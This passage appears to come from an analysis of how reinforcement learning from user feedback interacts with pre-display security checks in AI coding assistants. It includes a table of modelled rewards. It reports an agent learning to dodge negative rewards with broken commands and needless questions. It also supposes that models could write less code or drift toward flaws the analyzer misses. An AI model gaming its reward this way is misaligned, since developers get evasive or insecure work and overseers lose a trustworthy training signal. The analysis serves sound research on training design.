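Cursor uses a similar method for its coding agent, Composer. According to a summary by daily.dev, the company turns users' responses into rewards and releases a new version every five hours. The agent's edits then stayed in the code slightly more often. But the agent also learned to avoid negative rewards by issuing broken commands or asking unnecessary questions instead of editing. If security findings reduced the reward, an agent might likewise avoid them by writing less code.

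GitHub also uses reinforcement learning for Copilot's next-edit suggestions, but that alone doesn't show what the training rewards. No vendor seems to have said publicly that it includes security findings in this kind of training.

Checking suggestions before they are displayed could indirectly bring the check's findings into the training data. Nobody appears to have measured this, so the effects are inferences, and they depend on how the product records a suggestion that the check has hidden. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open imitation of Cursor's method in which the editor reports a rejection if the developer makes another edit or does not press Tab within ten seconds. If that timer started before the check hid the suggestion, the editor would report a rejection of code that the developer never saw. Another product might instead record that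 it showed nothing.

The difference matters for training. Assume that developers accept 40% of the suggestions they see, whether or not they are secure, and that the check hides whatever CodeQL flags. With the error rates from GPT-4o's short programs, that means 34% of insecure suggestions and about 11% of secure ones. Cursor's example reward then gives these averages:

| Record of a hidden suggestion | Average reward, insecure suggestion | Average reward, secure suggestion |
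|---|---|---|
| No check in use | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Nothing shown | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| Rejected | 0.01 | 0.11 |

In both cases with a check, training would favour secure code, more strongly if hidden suggestions count as rejected. But it would also discourage safe code that causes false alarms. Insecure code that CodeQL misses would still earn 0.15 on average, as much as secure code. Over many rounds, the model could shift toward flaws that the analyzer cannot detect.

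A check that repairs a suggestion before showing it causes a different problem. The developer accepts the second version, which the model wrote in response to a prompt that included the finding. Jackson and colleagues stress that their method works only with outputs from the current version of the model, and the same calculation assumes that each output is paired with the prompt that produced it. If the product credited the acceptance to the first draft, training would reinforce the flaw that the check had removed.

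A vendor could avoid this by recording the first draft, the finding, the repaired version and the developer's decision separately. It could then fine-tune on the repaired version and use the finding as a separate term in the reward. The first drafts would also show whether the model itself was improving, if someone judged them with a security oracle other than the analyzer.
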